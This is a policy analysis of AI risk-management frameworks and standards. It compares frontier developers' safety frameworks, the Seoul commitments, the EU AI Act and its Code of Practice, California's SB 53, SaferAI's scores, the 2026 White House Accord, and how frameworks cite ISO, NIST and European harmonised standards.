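Companies also decide which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues credit the company for publishing these criteria but note that it does not explain why the risks it leaves out fail to meet them. Most of these frameworks do not cover ordinary discrimination, so a developer could follow its framework and still supply the model behind the retailer's biased hiring tool.

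### What companies borrow from outside

When frontier frameworks use outside documents, it is often for information security, where many exist. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to align with "industry-standard security frameworks" and extend them where necessary. It gives the example of using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to work out how someone might steal a model. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to security levels from RAND, a US research institute. These references are useful because an outsider can look up the RAND level and ask whether the company has reached it.

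The frameworks rely much less on external standards for the central question of how dangerous a model is allowed to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds and do not fully align with international risk management standards. A company that looks for a limit in an external standard will probably have to choose one itself, as with NIST's Measure 2.11.

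Outside checks can be narrow as well. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework calls for a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran its evaluations on time without judging their quality. OpenAI's framework includes third-party audits of its security controls but, according to Stelling and colleagues, no audit of whether the company follows the framework as a whole.

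References to industry practice can also weaken a commitment. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found similar conditions elsewhere and summarized them as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". These clauses are understandable, because a company that pauses alone may only lose market share to a less careful rival. But if every company has one, a single careless release can lead all of them to relax their requirements.

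### The commitments and laws behind the frameworks

Many of these frameworks exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies choose the thresholds themselves under the commitments, with input from governments and others where appropriate.

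Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Those two still had none in mid-2026. By then, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework replaced its unilateral commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. This is a serious change because the thresholds in the Seoul commitments have little force without the promise to stop.

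One of the eleven actions in the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI is to advance the development and, where appropriate, the adoption of international technical standards. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and several cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their reports. These citations give some indication of how a company organises its work, but not of how much risk it accepts. The OECD does not audit the answers.

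The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the criteria in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories define measurable tiers and justify the level they consider acceptable.

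The Code therefore sets the list of risks and the form of the criteria, but the company still proposes the limit. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a regulator reads the company's justification. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rated companies' practices below the Code's standard, with gaps in independent oversight, threat modelling and measurable thresholds. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

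California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any, so one developer could cite the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and its main competitors' practices, while another could choose entirely different sources.

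Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that writes "we will pause training" can break that commitment much more easily than one that writes "we may consider pausing", so the law could encourage vague commitments. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and a developer may soon need one document that satisfies several states and the EU.

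| Instrument | Legal force | Reference to standards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | None by name | Many signatories have frameworks; leading companies have weakened their pause pledges |
| G7 code (2023) and OECD reports | Voluntary | Encourages companies to develop and adopt them | Reporting scheme running since 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Serves while harmonised standards are lacking | In use, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
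| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | Companies describe how they use them, but choose which | In force since January 2026 |

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one, and vague promises score lower than firm ones.

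The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for an average of 34%, the highest of any company. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gain would be in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. In analysis and evaluation it would score only 39%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying each other, but copying would help less with deciding how much risk is acceptable, because no company does that well.

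The study has several limits:

- It covers what companies wrote, and they may do more or less than that in practice.
- It rewards having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.
- It covers 2025 texts, including Anthropic's version 2.2.
- The researchers took their benchmark from an earlier paper by some of the same people, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.
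- They discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the results do not show how closely independent graders would agree.

They did publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, which lets readers check for themselves.

The Future of Life Institute instead gave seven experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and let them decide how much each indicator mattered, though not every expert graded every domain. The table shows only its grades for safety frameworks. These grades also draw on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

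| Company | SaferAI score (2025) | Future of Life Institute grade (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The companies rank in almost the same order in both studies, apart from Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta described more explicit threat scenarios and that Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. The 2026 experts saw newer documents and could weigh things differently. A gap of one percentage point or one grade step is too small to show that either company is safer. Both studies found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that independent oversight was weak.

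### Proposals for numerical risk limits

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to the probability of harm, whereas a capability threshold applies to what a model can do, which is only one factor in how much harm results.

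A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the difference:

extra deaths per year = attempts × increase in success rate × deaths per success × share of misuse that gets past the safeguards

Suppose that two groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, that a model would raise their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model adds 2 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 80 expected deaths a year. If safeguards stop 90% of the misuse, it adds 8. A company with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year could release the model only with the safeguards. A capability evaluation mainly informs the estimate of how much the model raises the chance of success, so its result would not depend on how many groups were trying.

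Nobody knows these numbers well. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 a year, the figure with safeguards ranges from 0.8 to 80, so it could fall below or above the limit. AI developers have very little data on catastrophes, whereas aviation engineers have records from millions of flights. A company could also choose convenient estimates and present the result as more scientific than it is.

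The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the decision depends on and lets outsiders dispute it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Several of the proposals that Ziosi and colleagues review use risk estimates to support capability thresholds. Analysts could use a calculation like this one to choose the threshold, and the company could then use the threshold for everyday decisions, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

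The benchmark behind SaferAI's criteria adds a second threshold for the safeguards. If the model scores above a certain level on laboratory troubleshooting, the safeguards must block at least a certain share of dangerous requests. If the company cannot meet the second threshold, it pauses. This would let a tester check whether safeguards are adequate, although someone still has to justify both thresholds.

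Another problem is choosing a baseline. Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with, for example, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can all pass and still raise the risk to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline avoids this. The retailer compared both versions of its tool with last year's recruiters, and OpenAI uses 2021 tools as its baseline for biology.

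### The White House Accord

The latest attempt to set common expectations is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

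1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

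These layers address some of the weaknesses the graders found. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, scored 0% on internal audit, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no advisory, audit or oversight body in xAI's framework. To do what it signed up to, xAI will have to create several things it apparently lacked. But the Accord mostly concerns governance, where good examples already existed, and does not set a level of acceptable risk.

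The Accord also names no standard for the controls and no qualifications for the auditor. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticises this in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for *Fortune*. She argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because the Accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a narrow scope that leaves out major risks. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews.

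The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. The company would probably gain business from the rules the article proposes, but the article's description of the gap is accurate. It is possible to be more specific. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, external evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned and technical skill in evaluating models.

The Accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

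| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the controls the auditors will assess, which is a little odd. An auditor who starts early could help identify gaps, but one who helps write the standards would later be checking their own work. Outsiders should be able to tell by February 2027 whether each company has appointed an auditor, but they may not know whether the auditor has found anything, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

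The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These standards may be six different documents. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors a common reference. Under SB 53, practices that the main developers agree on could also become the "industry-consensus best practices" that the law requires them to describe.

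The Accord does not penalise companies that miss deadlines. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that broke a promise might lose some goodwill at the White House, which may matter to firms that want government contracts. That is a weaker incentive than a fine, and it depends on who is in office.

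### Whether fixed standards would come too early

There are good reasons not to write detailed standards for frontier models yet. The field changes faster than standards bodies work, and a test written for today's models could be too easy by the time SC 42 finishes its series on testing AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus. Companies would also have a reason to train their models for a fixed test, and if an official document set a lenient limit, they could all stop improving once they met it. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores but accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open.

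On the other hand, the companies have had this discretion for several years, and it has not obviously led them to set stricter limits. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that each company interprets for itself. When the thresholds became inconvenient, leading developers loosened their promised responses to them. As with the retailer, the organisation that benefits sets the limit for the people who bear the harm, but here those people could include almost anyone. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the danger.

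The argument for waiting is convincing for test scores and numerical limits, where a wrong number could do harm and nobody has the data to choose a good one. It is much weaker for governance, because a developer can, without new science, appoint an internal auditor, publish its reasons whenever it relaxes a threshold, and keep the same baseline from one model to the next. It can also promise not to suppress or rewrite outside evaluators' findings, a measure on which all twelve companies in the 2025 study scored 0%.

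## Why framework writers refer to standards, and what can go wrong

Referring to a standard is attractive to people who write AI risk frameworks because the standard's committee supplies the detail and keeps it up to date. The reference's usefulness to readers depends on both the standard and the wording of the sentence that cites it.

### Forms of reference

The table shows the main forms. Where it names no country or standards body, the wording is invented.

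| Form | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A class of standards | Canada's "recognized standards" | Choose a standard, then follow it |
| A named document | Australia's instruction to apply the Essential Eight | Follow that document |
| A dated reference | ISO and IEC's citation of the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in ISO/IEC 23894 | Use that edition, even after a newer one appears |
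| An undated reference | "Follow ISO 31000" | Use whichever edition is current |
| A requirement | "Assess risks in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894:2023" | Use that document and no other |
| One acceptable way | "Use ISO/IEC 23894:2023 or show that another method achieves the same aims" | Use the standard or justify the alternative |
| A statement of resemblance | Australia's "aligned with" | Nothing |
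| A presumption of compliance | A harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act | Nothing, but using the standard brings a legal advantage |

One sentence can combine several forms of reference, and the weakest usually determines its effect. For example, "Organisations must apply recognised standards" uses a mandatory verb, but an organisation could choose a standard that requires very little.

A requirement to follow a standard is also only as strict as the standard itself. ISO/IEC 23894 consists mostly of advice, so an employer required to follow it can still decline that advice. A framework writer who wants a stricter requirement has to add a sentence that makes the advice in particular clauses mandatory.

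If a framework cites a standard without a date, the standards body can change the framework's guidance without the writer's agreement. ISO is revising ISO 31000, so "follow ISO 31000" will mean something new when the next edition appears, even if no one responsible for the framework has read it. A dated reference avoids this but slowly goes out of date. A reasonable compromise is to date the reference, promise to review each new edition within a set time, and let readers use the old edition until that review is done.

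Only a legislature can create a presumption of compliance. In the EU, the European Commission first asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. After they publish it, Commission officials check whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements. A company can choose another route, but it then has to show that it complies.

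The presumption covers only what the standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC are the two private bodies that the Commission asked for AI standards. The supplier of a hiring tool could follow EN 18286 and still have to prove separately that its training data met the Act's requirements. Because the standard addresses only one part of the law, CEN-CENELEC overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything".

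### When it makes sense to require planning

Most frameworks ask organisations to plan, assess and document, but let them choose the methods. Regulators in other fields have done the same, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when this makes sense. It sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Technology-based rules specify equipment or steps, performance-based rules specify results, and management-based rules require companies to plan how they will reach a public goal. These correspond roughly to the method, outcome and process levels.

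Meat processing is one of their cases. US inspectors used to check carcasses mainly by looking, touching and smelling, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required processors to use hazard analysis and critical control points, a food safety method that also appears in IEC 31010. A processor lists the hazards at each stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets its own limit for each point and records whether it keeps to the limits. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

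Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on two conditions.

| | Companies do similar things with stable technology | Companies differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Specify the method or the result | Specify the result |
| **Results are expensive to measure** | Specify the method | Require planning |

If inspectors can measure results cheaply, the government can set a target and let companies find the least expensive way to reach it. If companies are alike, the government can find one good method and require them all to use it. When neither is true, companies probably know better than the government how their work causes harm, and requiring them to plan makes use of that knowledge. The requirement can also make them look for problems they would otherwise have considered too expensive to study. An employer that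 had to test its hiring tool might discover that the tool was rejecting people the employer would have liked to hire.

AI meets these conditions in some cases and not in others.

| Case | Who knows most about the system? | How much do activities vary? | How hard are results to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for all AI | Usually the organisation or its supplier | Enormously | Often hard |
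| Hiring tools | The supplier, and often not the employer | Moderately | Easy for shortlisting rates, harder for the quality of the people hired |
| Frontier models | The developer | Few companies, but fast-changing technology | Very hard for catastrophes |

The argument fits a general framework such as NIST's well, because the framework covers widely varying systems and the government could not easily measure all their results. It also fits frontier models, with the reservation that developers, who know their own models better than anyone, still know little about how likely a catastrophe is.

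The fit is poorer for hiring tools. The retailer in the worked example could measure the gap in shortlisting rates using data on 800 applicants and a short formula. The same measure can still be used when the technology changes. US agencies adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1978 for paper tests and interviews, and anyone can calculate it for an AI tool. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a rule about results would be practical here. The employer may also know less about the tool than a regulator that has examined twenty such tools, which would remove part of the reason for deferring to the employer.

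Coglianese and Lazer, writing about binding rules, warn that companies will probably not carry out costly plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator designs the rule to make them do so. The meat processors had inspectors. A 1992 US rule on dangerous chemicals requires companies to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. A looser Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to plan to use less of them, but not to follow or publish their plans. Even there, a state-authorised planner has to certify each plan. Voluntary AI frameworks usually call for planning but have none of these checks, which give companies a reason to do it properly.

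### Expertise and value judgements

Few governments employ enough specialists to write good tests for AI, but standards committees can draw on people from companies, universities and public bodies in many countries. Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, describes JTC 21, the committee drafting the EU's AI standards, as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The Commission needed about a dozen officials to review all of the committee's drafts in February 2025, and writing them would have taken far more.

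But knowing how to measure harm does not qualify someone to decide how much of it is acceptable. A statistician can tell the retailer how to calculate the gap between two groups and how many applicants to test, but the statistician's opinion on whether a five-point gap is tolerable should count no more than an applicant's. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised this problem when she opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, she noted that the standards bodies would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

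It is hard to find out who makes these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate the work and that consultants should disclose their clients. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. According to the questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

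That finding is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines four very different groups, and a consultant with corporate clients might count as independent. The results are on an online platform that requires a login. The membership list there shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim until someone publishes the experts' affiliations.

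The Commission replies that the work needs people with technical skills and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. This is a fair defence of companies' role in writing tests, but a poor reason to let them settle value questions, since a company that will have to meet a limit has an interest in where it is set.

EU institutions also have limited power to block a bad standard. The Commission can refuse to cite it, and member states or the European Parliament can object after the Commission has cited it. But the Commission says it cannot interfere in technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements, so officials mostly accept or reject what the committee has written. The writer of a voluntary framework who cites ISO/IEC 42001 seldom has even this check. Framework writers can sensibly refer to standards for measurement and address value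 questions in the framework itself. If they cannot set a limit for every use of AI, the framework can at least specify who must approve the limit and whom they must consult.

### Standards that arrive late

A framework that refers to standards should need less rewriting, because standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw their documents. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) makes this case on behalf of business. It admits that writing standards is often slow compared with AI development, but argues that standards can still respond faster than regulation.

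In the EU, the regulation was ready before the standards. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
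| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline, the Commission updates its request, with a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the duties for high-risk AI enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
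| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery |

The first standard gained legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The others were still under development in October 2026.

Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, a tight timetable, and requirements in the Act that no existing international work covered. The committee also had to reach consensus among a large and varied membership. Making standards more representative usually makes them slower to write, because more groups have disagreements to resolve.

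The late standards then contributed to a delay in the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI, and legislators cited the late standards as one reason in the preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, which would have been hard on small suppliers. But the burden of the delay falls on the people the law protects, who did not cause it.

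CEN and CENELEC also tried to speed up the work. Normally a draft goes through a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and then a formal vote. Under the exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the Enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may build their systems around an edition with a serious fault that a critic had already found during the Enquiry.

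The gap is wider for newer technology. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was directing companies to its Code of Practice, which does not give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Schlenoff notes in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* that in early 2026 there were no consensus standards for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human instruction. A framework that relies on recognised standards for managing agents may therefore refer to standards that do not exist. Framework writers can guard against this by stating what organisations should do until a suitable standard is available.

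### Documents that change for political reasons

Some documents change faster than their users would like. For example, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove three subjects from its framework. The plan calls this a "recommended policy action", which sounds weaker than an executive order, but NIST has treated it as an assignment, listing it among the agency's tasks in the slides of its March *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In August 2026, a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described a revised version as in progress.

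The revision could affect what organisations do. In Govern 3, a category of the Core, NIST asks them to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, so it will probably rewrite or delete that category. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, does not depend on those terms, and NIST could keep it as it is. An employer that has built its hiring checks around Measure 2.11 will not know whether NIST has kept it unchanged until the new version appears.

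Australia's government cites version 1.0 of the NIST framework. This is a dated reference, meaning that it names a specific version, so the revision will not change the Australian documents. But NIST warns that it may update the framework's web pages as new versions become available, so an Australian employer who follows the link next year could read a text that the government never considered. The writer can prevent this by storing a copy of the cited version and linking to that. This is easy with a NIST document, which is free, but not with an ISO standard, which is under copyright.

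Terms can change too. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's long-standing web page on AI under a new title. It was last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House Accord was signed. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond today's systems, so a framework that took its definitions from NIST's current publications could confuse its readers.

An elected US government is entitled to revise NIST's guidance, but an employer in Melbourne who relies on that guidance cannot vote against the changes as Americans can. Framework writers outside the United States therefore have more reason to cite a specific dated version of NIST's guidance, or to rely on ISO, where no government can rewrite a standard alone. Politics affects ISO too, and the International Chamber of Commerce observes that some participants use standards projects to advance their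 own policy or trade interests.

### One standard for several countries

Companies that sell in several countries want to assess their systems only once. The International Chamber of Commerce argues that shared standards can provide a common approach even where laws differ, and that separate national requirements raise costs for businesses of every size.

The Australian Government used this reasoning for its 2024 standard. Its *Introduction to the standard* describes the recommended practices as "consistent with current international standards and best practice", and adds that this helps Australian organisations that operate abroad by matching other jurisdictions' expectations. Following the Australian standard does not mean complying with foreign laws, and the government does not promise that it does, but an exporter could easily conclude otherwise.

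Suppose an Australian company sells a hiring tool to employers in Germany. The company has adopted all ten guardrails and is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Australian government calls most important. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting that requirement because of "foundational differences" in the two management systems' concept of risk and purpose. The guardrails come from a national document that resembles the standard, so adopting them cannot show compliance with Article 17 either.

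An organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own objectives when it considers risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In practice, the Australian company might have a well-run system for meeting its business goals and still need to reorganise it around harm to German job applicants. It could use EN 18286 for this, or demonstrate compliance in its own way.

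The test results, complaint records and inventory of systems it compiled in Australia would still be useful evidence in Germany. Shared standards help most with vocabulary and measurement, because a sound way to calculate an error rate works equally well in both countries. They help less with documents that reflect the purpose of a particular law.

The International Chamber of Commerce wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible, and it lists the Commission's request for European standards as a possible cause of fragmentation. That complaint is reasonable for test methods, but using the international text unchanged for Article 17 would have kept costs down by accepting a system with a different aim from the one the article requires.

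Framework writers should therefore make modest, checkable claims about alignment, such as "This framework uses the same terms as ISO/IEC 42001." If exporters are an important audience, a short list of each major market's additional requirements would help them more than a general assurance.

### References too vague to fail

Flexibility is probably the most common reason for referring to standards in general terms. A small shop and a large bank can both align with recognised standards in ways that suit them. But the instruction may be so general that no organisation could fail to follow it.

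Framework writers could borrow two criteria from the checklist the Commission uses to review harmonised standards. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that they can show compliance objectively. Few sentences in voluntary frameworks would meet these criteria. Writers can quickly test a draft by asking how an organisation could fail each instruction.

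| Wording | How an employer could fail |
|---|---|
| "Manage bias in line with recognised standards" | It is hard to see how |
| "Manage bias in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | By having no process for assessing impacts on people, but not by having a biased tool |
| "Before testing the tool, record the largest gap you will accept and who approved it. Do not use a tool that exceeds it." | By having no dated limit, or by using a tool that exceeded it |

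The last wording still lets the employer choose the limit. It resembles the food safety rule, under which processors set their own limits but must then keep to them. An employer could choose a very generous limit, but it would have to write the number down, and a customer, journalist or court might later ask about it.

Framework writers sometimes have a good reason to be vague. A voluntary framework works only if organisations adopt it, and many would avoid one that they could visibly fail. But an instruction too vague to fail doesn't help careful organisations, and careless ones can quote it in their brochures. Including a few instructions specific enough to fail, where the possible harm is greatest, would reduce adoption only slightly and make the rest of the document more credible.

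### Who pays to read the standards

Referring to a standard saves a government the work of writing and maintaining technical text. Readers bear part of the cost, because ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. An assessor who wanted all five documents in the chain from ISO/IEC 42001 to IEC 31010 and ISO/IEC 42005 would pay several hundred Swiss francs. If 5,000 companies spent 500 francs each, they would pay 2.5 million francs, which might be more than it would cost to write a free guide.

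A bank would hardly notice the price of a standard, but a ten-person firm might, and so might a rejected job applicant who wants to check whether an employer followed the standard it cites.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. In March 2024, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure and overturned a 2021 judgment in the Commission's favour, according to Euronews (2024). The court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people should have free access to the law.

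The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. EN 18286 has met that condition since October 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes and lists of participants. That question matters because the committee has already made its value judgements by the time a standard is final.

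The ruling means that users of a voluntary framework can have a weaker right to see the rules than companies under a binding law. People have a right of access to EN 18286 because it has legal effects. ISO/IEC 42001 has no legal effects when an Australian framework merely mentions it, so an Australian employer has to buy it.

Standards bodies can reasonably reply that sales help pay for their work. If every standard were free, the money would have to come from somewhere else. Governments could provide it, but higher fees for taking part would drive out charities and small companies, which the committees already have too few of. Framework writers can avoid most of this problem by explaining the necessary steps in their own words, as the National Artificial Intelligence Centre did with its seven assessment steps. Readers then need to buy the standard only if they want a certificate or more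 detail.

### Remedies tried so far

The EU pays some groups to take part in writing standards. According to the European Commission, average yearly grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, received €1.65 million in a different kind of grant. The total is about €4.2 million, for work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI.

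The money seems to have had some effect. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the European standards on AI risk management and quality management, including EN 18286. The trade unions lead the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS appears to follow the AI work mainly from a distance. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that many more fundamental rights experts were taking part than for other product safety laws, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality network Equinet.

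However, attending meetings does not guarantee influence. Even the leader of a working group, who runs its meetings, cannot dictate the text. The Commission also reports that the groups it funds still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of participating and a lack of experience with standards. A company can send the same engineer to meetings for three years, while a charity with one specialist has to miss some.

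Transparency has improved less. When the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission properly reviews standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. This may not be enough, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules. Under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, unless the information is in official minutes or the person agrees.

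The United States has concentrated on the early stages of standards development. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes after asking the public for comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The first topics were the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. People who could never attend years of committee meetings can contribute by sending NIST a few pages of comments.

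A zero draft has little effect on the later stages. The committee can change any part of it, including the parts that came from public comments, and its members still have to reach a consensus, which was one cause of delay in Europe. NIST could make the pilot more informative by publishing a comparison of each zero draft with the resulting standard. Contributors could then see whether their comments were kept, and other governments could judge whether the method was worth copying.

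## Specifying the assessment procedure directly

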